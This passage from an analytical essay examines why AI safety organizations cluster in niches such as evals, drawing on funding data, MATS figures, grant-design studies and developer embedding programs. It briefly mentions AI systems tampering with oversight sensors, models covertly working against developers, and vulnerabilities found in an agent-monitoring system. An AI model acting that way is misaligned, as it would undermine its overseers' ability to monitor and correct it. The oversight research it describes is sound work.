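A field can also fill up with quick results even if nobody chooses a topic for career reasons. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the field selects for people who work on easy problems. He compares most AI safety researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there.

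He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another topic. If she had continued, she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed that she had produced nothing.

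Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the right answer. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. They can't easily tell whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely, but they can see he is making progress on something.

The effect can be large. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between a hard problem and an easy one. In each grant period, each person has an 80 percent chance of a visible result on the easy problem or a 20 percent chance on the hard one, and anyone without a result leaves. On average, 40 people remain on the easy problem and 10 on the hard one after one period, and 32 and 2 remain after two. The hard problem's share has dropped from 50 percent to about 6 percent, although nobody copied anyone and the funders never preferred the easy problem for its own sake.

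In O'Connor's simulations, however, selection often favoured the bold labs. The same could happen in AI safety if funders could recognize success on a hard problem and rewarded it generously. Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest where even good progress on the hard problem is difficult to recognize, or where that progress takes longer than a grant lasts.

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation. He also describes newcomers who "flinch away" from hard problems. Carol, another imaginary researcher, realizes that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether a solution could avoid relying on accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She may later justify this by saying the easier work is still useful progress. More often, in Wentworth's view, she never thinks about it, because the people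 around her treat her work as useful.

Carol's story is closer to herding than Alice and Bob's is, because her colleagues influence her through their approval. But Wentworth is guessing at what researchers think, and he admits that they would probably call his account unfair.

### Is the easy work the wrong work?

Selection for easy problems causes crowding only if the harder work would have been more valuable. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could be the right ones. A reviewer of his essay argued a year later that much of what he calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability".

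In the example with 100 newcomers, a person on the hard problem gets a result a quarter as often as one on the easy problem. Moving people to the easy problem is therefore a mistake only if a result on the hard problem is worth more than four times as much. That threshold drops as more people work on the easy problem, because each additional result there is worth less.

Wentworth thinks the hard problems are worth far more because, in his view, the popular work does not bring anyone closer to controlling an AI much more capable than humans. But he assumes this in his essay and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. Readers can accept his explanation of why researchers cluster without accepting this premise.

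Some critics think he has misjudged which problems are hopeless. One replied that theoretical objections to debate and to eliciting latent knowledge do not rule out a workable combination of imperfect methods, and that people may be giving up at the first apparent obstacle. If these critics are right, Alice was wrong to leave, and Bob may be working on something important.

Another critic drew a comparison with the history of AI, where many language researchers dismissed neural networks as a shallow imitation of understanding before the networks turned out to be a large step forward. The critic added that the papers that mattered most were often unpopular when they came out. Popularity was therefore a poor guide to value, which gives Wentworth some support as well.

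Wentworth makes a partial exception for interpretability. He thinks most of the work is poor but that the selection pressures are not too bad. His argument therefore applies less to interpretability, the topic with the most new organizations on the 2025 list.

Records of who left each topic, and why, would help to test Wentworth's argument. In one small case, a critic claimed that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, and that a selection committee's advice and past fellows' feedback had informed the decision. He also described a general shift among mentors from theoretical to empirical work. Wentworth's argument predicts this shift, but more capable AI models may also have contributed to it by making experiments more informative.

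### Missing founders or rejected proposals?

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, writes in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that perhaps most of the activities that would help have no significant project behind them. He says this is mainly because funders don't receive promising applications for them. If funder caution explained the clustering, we would instead expect founders to propose unusual projects and funders to turn them down.

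His examples include policy work in neglected countries, security software to make AI models harder to steal, and technology for verifying international treaties on AI. He also wants better ways to track AI incidents and to detect dangerous behaviour by AI systems in use. Some of these areas have a little activity, but he thinks they need much more.

If Muehlhauser is right, most of the shortage arises before any reviewer reads a proposal. But funders decide what counts as "promising", so an overcautious funder that dismissed strange proposals as unpromising would also believe it received few good ones. Muehlhauser was also recruiting people to search for founders, which gave him a reason to emphasize the gaps. Still, Coefficient Giving's willingness to pay for the search suggests it believes founders are missing.

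Founders' expectations could produce the same lack of applications. Suppose a founder gives up time and income worth 2 to prepare a proposal, and a grant is worth 10 to her. She knows of several evals groups with grants, so she estimates a 40 percent chance of getting one for evals. She has never heard of a grant for treaty verification and puts her chances there at 10 percent. By her estimates, she would gain 2 on average by proposing evals and lose 1 by proposing treaty verification, so she proposes evals.

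Her estimate for treaty verification may be badly wrong. The funder might be ready to accept 40 percent of such proposals too, but nobody finds out because nobody applies. The funder sees no applications and concludes that founders aren't interested. This can continue indefinitely, even if the funder isn't cautious.

Some testimony fits this explanation. Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), written soon after he started Apollo, suggested there might be a "stand-off" in which funders were waiting for good opportunities while potential founders hesitated because money had become scarcer. He also suspected that disappointing results from earlier grants had made funders more conservative.

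Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, replied that she would be excited to fund some potential new organizations, but that people who started one after reading his essay would not necessarily find it easy to raise money from her. A potential founder could reasonably have thought this too uncertain to quit a job for.

Other people in the field believe that the same funder avoids groups that might say something controversial, and that applicants learn these limits by watching who loses funding. They infer this mostly from individual cases and private conversations. One participant in the same discussion instead thought the field was small and offered few exciting projects to fund.

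If pessimism about funding keeps founders away, a clear offer of money should attract them. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months, for everything from small computing costs to seed funding for new research organizations. The announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, called it partly an experiment to understand the demand for funding, and encouraged people to express interest even if they weren't sure their project fitted.

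Muehlhauser still reported a lack of promising applications that December, so the offer evidently did not fill the gaps. This is only weak evidence against the explanation based on expectations, because the call was for technical research and many of the gaps he lists are in policy or security, where founders had no new reason to expect a grant.

A British program drew a stronger response. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its first call for proposals attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Specialists from outside the usual AI safety organizations will evidently apply when they know money is available.

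But these were research projects, and a professor who wins such a grant usually keeps a university post, whereas the founder of an organization often has to give up a job. AISI's experience is therefore some evidence that expectations affect what researchers propose, but weaker evidence about founders. Interviews with people who considered starting an organization and decided against it would be better evidence.

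### Are evals a comfortable choice?

Founders and funders might also prefer evals because they are less controversial than the alternatives. In 2026, an adviser to ControlAI, an advocacy group, argued that evals suit people who worry about human extinction but don't want to say so publicly. As evidence, the adviser reported that a Google search for "extinction" found no results on AISI's website, two on METR's and one on Apollo's. The argument was also an appeal for donors to support ControlAI instead.

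One participant in the discussion agreed that evals have this attraction, and thought people choose them partly because reporting facts seems cooperative, while campaigning for regulation could cause conflict. Another replied that evals stop being comfortable when the results call for action that developers won't like.

Most of the objections concerned the critic's wider claim that evals are harmful. The critic argued that evals help only if the law stops developers from releasing dangerous models, and that no such law exists. Opponents pointed to the European Union's AI Act and to state laws in California and New York, and one said evaluators had helped get regulations passed. Others argued that governments find it easier to require tests that already exist. Another objection was that the critic had not seriously considered why evaluators think their work is useful.

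If the objectors are right, founders could have chosen evals because they expected them to be useful. Comfort could still have been a second motive, but the search results are poor evidence for it. An organization can discuss the same dangers in other words, as Apollo Research did when it wrote about catastrophic risk at its launch. An evaluator may also avoid alarming language because it depends on developers for access to their models, whatever first drew its founders to evals. Better evidence would come from people who turned down advocacy work for evals and explained why.

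Wentworth makes a similar argument about AI companies. He imagines a chief executive who wants to be first to build very capable AI and consults two safety thinkers. One believes that racing is incompatible with safety, while the other's views allow some racing. The executive adopts a version of the second view as company policy. Choices like this could favour safety research that is compatible with continued AI development, including evals.

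Neither argument requires herding, because each person or company could make the comfortable choice regardless of what others choose. If comfort does matter, they are responding separately to the same pressures, and publishing better evidence about neglected topics would do little to change their choices.

### Founders who trained together

If shared training makes organizations alike, founders who trained in the same place should start similar groups. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that MATS has trained 446 fellows and that around 10 percent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo and Timaeus. Kidd gives the same percentage for alumni from before 2025 but includes those who founded teams as well as organizations, so there may be fewer new organizations than the percentage suggests.

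Apollo and other groups now supply mentors to MATS, so ideas can pass from one generation of founders to the next, as they do from advisers to students in O'Connor's model. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, several alumni mentioned starting organizations to pursue a specific research agenda. Some of these agendas may have come from their mentors and others from the founders themselves.

MATS is also selective. It accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, according to Kidd. If its alumni start similar organizations, that could be because MATS selected similar people, as well as because of the training they received.

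The choice of mentors may matter even more, because it determines which topics fellows can learn. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 and 27 percent of those who applied for winter 2026. Kidd wrote that MATS defers a lot to a committee of experts when choosing mentors, and conceded that the choice of committee introduces some bias. One critic said deferring to committees makes it easy to avoid responsibility, but credited MATS staff with being willing to defend their research priorities directly.

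A committee that examines each mentor's work is not in a cascade, because it uses its own evidence. But one error by the committee could remove a topic from the whole program.

The influence of training is hard to separate from that of money, because Coefficient Giving is a major funder of MATS and, under its earlier name, also helped to fund Apollo at the start. Alumni with other sources of money are more informative. Theorem, an AI security start-up that MATS alumni also co-founded, has venture capital. This one case suggests that founders with the same training can end up in different niches when their money comes from elsewhere, although Theorem's founders may have chosen their niche before they looked for investors.

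Social contacts can also matter. Kidd believes he would probably have struggled to make the connections he needed to expand MATS without a workshop he attended in the winter of 2021–22. Founders who meet funders at the same events may hear the same opinions about what the field needs.

Some founders imitate deliberately. Hobbhahn says new groups don't need a great research agenda at the start. They can spend a year or so replicating other people's work, extending existing agendas or taking on projects from established organizations, and develop their own ideas as they gain skill. A me-too entrant that follows this advice copies in order to learn, whether or not its founders think the niche is the most valuable one.

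Hobbhahn also argues that such groups take little away from the rest of the field, because many of the people they employ would otherwise be unable to work on AI safety. His argument is weaker for experienced people who could have worked on something neglected. It also depends on the groups moving on to different research, which one could check by comparing their work at founding with their work two or three years later.

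### How well each explanation fits

In this table, "plausible" means that testimony supports an explanation and no measurement contradicts it. None of the explanations has enough evidence for a higher grade.

| Mechanism | Prediction for AI safety | Evidence | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational cascade | Founders join a niche despite their own doubts because others did | One researcher's impression of how people reacted to MIRI; Apollo Research gives other reasons for its choice | Weak |
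| Career rewards | Newcomers choose topics with quick, visible results | Testimony from a MATS mentor and an applicant | Plausible for researchers, unclear for founders |
| Selection by visible results | People on hard problems leave, and people on easy ones keep their funding | Wentworth's argument; a shift to empirical work at MATS | Plausible for clustering, unproven for waste |
| Funder caution | Funders reject unusual proposals | Disputed testimony; Muehlhauser reports few promising applications | Unclear |
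| Expectations about funding | Founders don't propose what they expect funders to reject | Hobbhahn's testimony; the response to UK AISI's call, which was for research projects | Plausible |
| Avoiding controversy | Founders and funders prefer work that doesn't require them to discuss extinction | Critics' testimony and a search of three websites | Weak |
| Deliberate imitation | New groups begin by copying existing research | Hobbhahn's advice to founders | Plausible as a temporary stage |
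| Shared training | Founders from the same program start similar groups | MATS figures on alumni who became founders, with no comparison group | Plausible, but hard to separate from shared funding |

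## Where do the models fail for AI safety?

Most of the models were built for large sciences and markets, where many people choose separately, niches fill up, and the reward goes to whoever finds an answer first. AI safety differs in all these ways, which makes similar organizations less wasteful than the models imply in some respects and more wasteful in others.

### One buyer instead of many choosers

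Herding requires many people who each make their own choice. In AI safety, one funder, Coefficient Giving, provides more than half of the philanthropic money that Manifund counted, so similar organizations may reflect its opinion. It also advises dozens of other funders, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026. The post says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, enough to employ dozens or hundreds of people. If one such grantmaker decides the field needs auditors, several auditing groups may appear within a year without any founder copying another.

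A single funder can reduce crowding, because it gains nothing from business stealing. In the six-team example, it would choose the planner's arrangement, with four teams in niche A and two in niche B. It needs only a rough estimate of B's value to do this. If it knows that A is worth 100, it will choose this arrangement if it values B at between about 34 and 70 (the true value is 60). Models of competition therefore overstate crowding in a field with one reasonably well-informed funder.

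The models can understate crowding if the funder is badly wrong about a niche's value. A funder that valued B at only 15 would put all six teams in A, which is worse than the result of competition. Founders with their own money and different opinions would be unlikely to all make that mistake.

A single funder can also do about as much harm as an informational cascade. If the funder picks a niche for everybody using evidence that is right 60 percent of the time, the field is right 60 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent in the earlier cascade example. Good public evidence can break a cascade by changing the next founder's mind, but when one funder chooses for everybody, the evidence has to change that funder's mind.

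Interpretability may be an example. Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, reports in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The article also says that funders and researchers in the field are often friends, colleagues or partners. A founder who hears the same opinion from five friends may treat it as five pieces of evidence, even if all five got it from one grantmaker. A single buyer's error and herding would then reinforce each other.

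But the funder doesn't dictate every topic. Coefficient Giving tells founders to pitch their own ideas if they are better than those on its list, and its technical team pitches neglected work to potential grantees, according to MATS's description of a placement there (*Coefficient Giving*). Some groups also have many other funders. METR names 17 supporters or groups of supporters, and Coefficient Giving is not among them.

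### A field too small to fill its niches

In the six-team example, niche A becomes crowded only when enough teams are available. With only two teams, total output is higher if both work in A (51) than if they split up (48). Both would also choose A, because each expects 25.5 there, while the second team would get only 18 alone in B. Working in the same niche is therefore the better allocation, though someone who saw two similar organizations and an empty niche might suspect herding.

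A third team, however, adds only 14.7 in A and would add 18 in B, yet it joins A because its share there is 21.9. How many teams a niche can hold depends on how hard its problem is. If each team's chance of success were 5 percent instead of 30, the planner would put the first ten teams in A and the eleventh in B, while competing teams would keep joining A until it held 23. A field working on very hard problems can therefore have many similar teams before any of them would add more elsewhere, and models that assume its niches are already full overstate how crowded it is.

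Marius Hobbhahn argued in 2023 for more AI safety organizations because he believed the field was far too small. He thought the applicants to his own organization, Apollo Research, were enough to staff a handful of new groups. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. He admitted that he had no solid method for this estimate and that founding an organization had biased him.

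Hobbhahn assumed that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment, compared with 130,000 on the Manhattan Project. He wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years and doubted that existing organizations could expand that fast. He therefore proposed that funders support groups of up to five people for about a year of research, at $100,000 to $300,000 per person. He thought the loss would be small even if more than half of the new groups failed.

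Ajeya Cotra's reply for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, shows how a shortage of grantmakers can look like caution. She wrote that the organization wanted to spend more on AI safety, but that she was the only person there who focused mainly on funding technical research. She had started in November 2022 and spent her first months on applicants who had lost funding in the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She had put off an open call for proposals because she couldn't have kept up with the applications.

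She also held people to a higher standard when they wanted to start an organization than if they had applied for money to retrain. In Open Philanthropy's experience, seed funding often led to complications, particularly with younger founders. A grantmaker in this position may rely on people and topics she already knows because investigating unfamiliar ones takes time. That would cause clustering even if she did not mind risk.

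Manifund now counts 70 full-time staff at Coefficient Giving who work on AI safety, and Cotra has since moved to METR. Transformer reports that applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says the problem is missing projects and lists dozens of them, including "additional specialized third-party auditors". Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals so its staff could spend more time finding founders for such projects.

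According to the same post, money still sits unused because there are too few grantmakers. One commenter disputed this and named five organizations, including METR and Apollo, that could absorb an extra $10 million. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that an organization can have a funding gap because it wants to depend less on one funder, because it is waiting for a review, or because it could use the money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard for additional spending.

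That last reason is a judgement about marginal value. The funder evidently expects the next dollar to do more elsewhere than at some successful groups. We can't tell from the reply which groups these are, or whether they include evals groups. But the objection that the field is too small to be crowded was stronger in 2023 than it is now.

### Work that developers ask for

Founders may also choose the same niche because somebody wants the work done. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests of unreleased models to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. Developers have therefore wanted this work for about as long as the evals groups on the 2025 list have existed.

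This demand grew in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other organizations.

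In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations whose staff would assess its systems from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for each. Apollo Research published its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

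| Organization | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice (six people for four months) |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards |
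| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are (six weeks) |

A count by topic might put all four in one cluster even though their tasks are different. Only Apollo's and METR's overlap. The niches may also have room for many more people. If five developers each wanted a team like Apollo's year-round, that one kind of assessment would take 30 full-time people. METR and Apollo together had only 50 staff on the 2025 list.

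Demand can also make existing organizations change in the same way at the same time. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* reported that Apollo had spent the previous couple of months preparing to work inside developers. Transluce expects its pilot to lead to a larger program of the same kind. Neither group had to copy the other, because both could see that developers were starting to let outside evaluators in.

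The developers may have imitated each other. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access after Anthropic had promised the same. This resembles firms matching their competitors for fear of falling behind. The demand could therefore have spread by imitation even if the evaluators who met it were not herding.

All four groups existed before these agreements, so the agreements can't explain why they were founded, but the prospect of similar ones may attract the next founders. The attraction isn't always money. METR accepts free use of AI models from developers but no funding, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs and equipment. Founders of similar nonprofits would still need a donor, although one might be easier to persuade if a developer had already agreed to use their work. Start-ups can hope for more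 money. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Developers may also want work that is worth more to them than to the public. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of what Altman promised. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

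Models that leave out customers overstate crowding when developers ask for the tests that reduce danger most. They understate it when developers mainly want a respected name attached to their safety work, because that demand draws in teams that add little.

### When a second test is worth having

A second success adds little in a race for a discovery, but repeating a safety test that found nothing can be valuable when a missed danger would do serious harm. The first test may have missed something, and the next AI model will need testing again.

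Suppose a new model has a 5 percent chance of containing a certain danger, and a test catches the danger 70 percent of the time when it is present. Missing the danger costs 1,000, and each test costs 1. If tests miss independently, two tests will both miss a danger that is present 9 percent of the time, and three will all miss it 2.7 percent of the time.

Now suppose that one-fifth of dangers can't be detected by any test of this type. If each test catches 87.5 percent of the rest, a single test still catches 70 percent overall. Further tests help much less, because the chance of a miss can't drop below 20 percent.

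| Number of tests | Chance of a miss, independent | Value of last test, independent | Chance of a miss, shared blind spot | Value of last test, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 35.0 | 30.0% | 35.0 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 10.5 | 21.3% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 3.2 | 20.2% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.9 | 20.0% | 0.1 |

Three tests are worth their cost if their misses are independent, but only two are if the tests share a blind spot. The second similar test is worth funding in both cases, so a rule that treated all duplication as waste would overstate crowding. With a shared blind spot, a third similar test is worth only 0.5, while one that used a different method and caught 70 percent of all dangers, including those in the blind spot, would be worth 7.4. Testers who share an assumption can all fail together, like the companies that developed drugs against TIGIT, so a model that treats their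 errors as independent understates crowding.

Outside evaluators have shared at least one blind spot because, until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents, including one in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. More groups testing final versions would have missed it too. Apollo has an interest in arguing this because it wants to work inside developers, but its point about timing holds regardless.

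Some evidence also suggests that a second look finds new problems. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Staff from METR and Redwood Research had a similar result at OpenAI in October. Anthropic gave a reason to expect this when it exchanged tests with OpenAI in 2025, saying that no single team could explore all the useful ideas for such tests (quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*).

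These cases suggest that the first outside tester is valuable, but they don't show how much a third or fourth would add. Two teams could estimate that by testing the same system separately and comparing what they find. Suppose one finds 10 weaknesses, the other finds 12, and 8 are the same. The second team found 80 percent of the first team's weaknesses, so if its 12 are also 80 percent of the total, there are about 15. Together the teams have found 14, which leaves little for a third team to find. If only 3 were the same, the estimate would be 40, and the teams would have found 19. Both estimates would be too low if the teams tended to miss the same weaknesses.

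Extra tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a safe model 5 percent of the time, at least one of three independent tests will flag it 14 percent of the time. False alarms could cause costly delays or make developers take alarms less seriously.

### If time is short

Many people in AI safety expect AI systems to match or surpass human researchers within a few years. If they are right, research that takes longer than that may come too late to help. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects this within two years might think acting is more important than writing papers. A similar argument applies to choosing a topic, and would make clustering around quick results more reasonable than it is in ordinary science.

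Suppose a team can either finish one quick project a year for four years, each worth 1, or spend the four years on a slow project worth 8. The slow project is worth twice as much in total, but nothing if time runs out before the team finishes it.

| Chance each year that time runs out | Expected value of quick projects | Expected value of slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 33% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
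| 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The team should choose the slow project if the yearly risk is below about a third, and the quick ones if it is higher. By the standards of ordinary science, where the risk is close to zero, every quick project would look like a waste. Models of career rewards therefore overstate crowding if researchers who seem to be chasing visible results are choosing quick projects because they may run out of time.

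But a field that always expects time to run out soon never starts slow work. If it estimates the risk at 50 percent every year, it will choose quick projects every year. If the true risk is 10 percent, the field has a 66 percent chance of still having time left after four years, but its work will be worth 4 instead of 8. It may then repeat the mistake for another four years. The quick projects won't reveal the mistake, because each one succeeds.

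Even if a field is right about the risk, it shouldn't put everyone on quick work. Each additional quick result is likely to be worth less as more teams join, while the first team on a slow problem has no competitors. In the 50 percent case, a slow project becomes the better choice once crowding has cut the value of additional quick projects by about half. Short time therefore justifies more clustering on quick topics, but not leaving slow topics with no one working on them.

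People who expect little time can also draw the opposite conclusion about what to do first. Hobbhahn, who used 2033 or earlier in his own planning, wanted the field to grow quickly at the start so that some people could take on research that becomes useful later. Coefficient Giving responded to forecasts of shorter timelines by putting more effort into creating projects that nobody had proposed.

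AI may also make slow research faster. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Cotra expected AI systems to play a growing part in safety plans. If AI systems could soon do in months what now takes years, a problem that now looks too slow to solve in time might become practical. Somebody would still need to understand the problem well enough to direct the work and check the results, which is a reason to keep a few people on it now.

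### Telling herding from its rivals

A funder could test for herding directly by randomly splitting potential founders into three groups and asking them to rank several topics. Before ranking, one group would see which topics other founders had chosen with their own money, another would see which topics the funder had supported, and the third would see neither list. If only the first list moved people towards popular topics, they would be following other founders, whereas if only the second did, they would be responding to the funder. Either list might also contain real information about a topic's value, so the funder would need to give everyone the same evidence about the topics.

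If Coefficient Giving described a missing project before it recruited the founder, its judgement explains the resulting organization better than imitation by the founder does. Dated lists of the gaps it wanted to fill would settle the question for many existing organizations.

Demand from developers offers another test. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine. If demand attracts founders, new evals groups should choose those areas, including any that METR and Apollo have left alone. If founders are copying, their groups should resemble METR and Apollo, even where no developer has asked for more of the same work. Founders drawn by demand should also lose interest if developers end their programs.

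The small-field explanation predicts that newcomers will spread out as a niche fills, whereas herding predicts that they'll keep joining for at least a while after better opportunities open elsewhere. Telling the two apart would require estimating marginal value, perhaps by comparing what different evaluators find in the same system.

Researchers could use founders' forecasts to test the argument from short timelines. If it explains founders' choices, those who expect less time should choose quicker projects than those who expect more, even when both know the same people and have the same funder. Founders should also move to slower work if their forecasts lengthen. If founders are herding, their topics should depend more on what previous founders chose than on their own forecasts. Funders could ask for the forecasts on the application form, before anyone knows which topics will become popular.

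## Which funding arrangements change what newcomers work on?

When too many teams work in one niche, the simplest remedy is for funders to offer money for work in another. Funders have also tried longer grants, lotteries, and votes that let one reviewer overrule a panel. In AI safety, they have begun to recruit founders for projects that nobody has proposed. Few studies of these arrangements measure which topics people choose, and even fewer look at newcomers.

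### Paying people to change topic

A directed call names a topic and sets money aside for it. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who won grants from the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation (NSF) with matched controls. After the award, the winners' publications became more similar to the grant's topic than the controls' did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy research program that explicitly aims to attract new scientists to the field, and smaller for general calls from NSF's traditional directorates.

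Some winners may have planned to change direction before they applied, which matching can't rule out. A program that picks newcomers will also show more movement than one that picks specialists, because specialists are already close to the topic. ARPA-E also chooses projects differently. Its program directors select them without a panel and favour proposals that reviewers disagree about, according to *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026). The larger effect could come from the call, the choice of winners or both.

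Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied calls in which NIH set money aside for particular topics to estimate how much it costs to make a scientist change direction. NIH staff told him they use these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants, although requests from Congress also influence the choice of topics.

His data contained more than 20 million pairs, each matching a scientist with a call they could have answered. On average, the scientist in a pair had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying. A call's similarity to the scientist's earlier papers mattered far more than its budget. In one version of his estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying about four times as much as a comparable increase in money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that being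 in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

NIH would have to offer a scientist about four times as much expected funding to make them change direction by one standard deviation. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. A change of that size is small. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing one against a monkey relative of HIV.

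Myers also estimated that scientists were less likely to answer a call when they could expect more competitors.

These results are compatible with those of Popp and colleagues because that study followed scientists who had already won a grant, whereas Myers studied everyone who might have applied. A funding call can greatly change what a few people work on while nearly everyone else ignores it. That may be enough to fill a niche that needs only one or two teams.

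But switching costs limit which moves are worthwhile. In the six-team example, competition left five teams in niche A and one in B, and moving one of the five to B would raise the total by 5.4. If retraining that team costs more than that, the field does better to leave it in A. Switching also draws established researchers away from the subjects they worked on before, according to the Sloan Foundation, which funded research by Popp and a colleague on this question.

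New investigators made up only 20 percent of applicants to the directed calls that Myers studied, compared with 26 percent of applicants to NIH's open competitions, even though a newcomer who hasn't yet specialized should be cheaper to redirect. He also found that the scientists who pursued the directed grants were more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost of redirecting them. NIH's calls therefore seem to have worked partly by attracting strong established researchers, and a young field has few of them.

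### More time and more room to fail

Funding for a neglected topic won't attract people who expect to lose it before they have results. Azoulay and Li (2022) argue in *Scientific Grant Funding* that funders must design grants with the possibility of failure in mind, so that recipients explore new avenues instead of staying with safe ones.

The best-known evidence comes from Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), who compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research, with accomplished scientists who depended on NIH grants. The institute gives its investigators long appointments and considerable freedom, and tolerates early failure. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and are harder to renew after a failure. The Hughes investigators published highly cited papers at a much higher rate, but they also published more papers that were cited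 less than any of their earlier ones.

The increase in both hits and flops fits the idea that tolerance encourages risk. If the institute had only picked more reliable scientists, flops should have been rarer. But it chooses people it expects to do exceptional work, and its selectors may notice boldness or a promising unpublished result. The comparison adjusted for scientists' earlier records but not for what only the selectors knew, and bold scientists might have had more hits and more flops under any funder. Hughes investigators also differ from NIH grantees in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerance.

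A survey experiment avoids the selection problem, although it measures intentions instead of results. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academic researchers a hypothetical grant with randomly varied terms and asked how it would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made only tenured researchers more willing to take risks. Both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed.

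Founders of AI safety organizations don't have tenure, so longer grants may not make them bolder, but they could still change which founders remain. In the earlier example of 100 newcomers divided equally between a hard problem and an easy one, 2 people remained on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one after two grant periods. If the funder instead gave one grant lasting both periods and asked for one result by the end, about 18 would remain on the hard problem and 48 on the easy one. The hard problem's share of those remaining would rise from 6 percent to 27 percent, even if nobody's attitude to risk changed. The funder would also spend more, because it would keep paying people who had no result in the first period.

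### Lotteries and golden tickets

If NIH's lower renewal rates for risky grants reflect reviewers' caution, a funder might choose some grants partly by lottery or give more weight to a single enthusiastic reviewer. Peer review already involves a good deal of chance. Wang cites a study of Australian grants which estimated that 59 percent of the funded applications could have been rejected by different reviewers, and that only 9 percent of all applications would have been funded whoever reviewed them.

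A partial lottery makes the element of chance in grant review explicit. Reviewers first remove weak proposals, and the funder then draws winners from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand does this in one of its programs, and its applicants favour the method by about two to one. A lottery gives an unusual proposal that passes review the same chance as the others, but it doesn't affect what people propose. If 80 of 100 qualifying proposals are for evals, about 80 percent of the winners will be too.

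A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given reviewers golden tickets since 2017, and NSF has proposed trials. The tickets could change many decisions. In one set of 239 unfunded Swiss proposals, 22 percent had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line.

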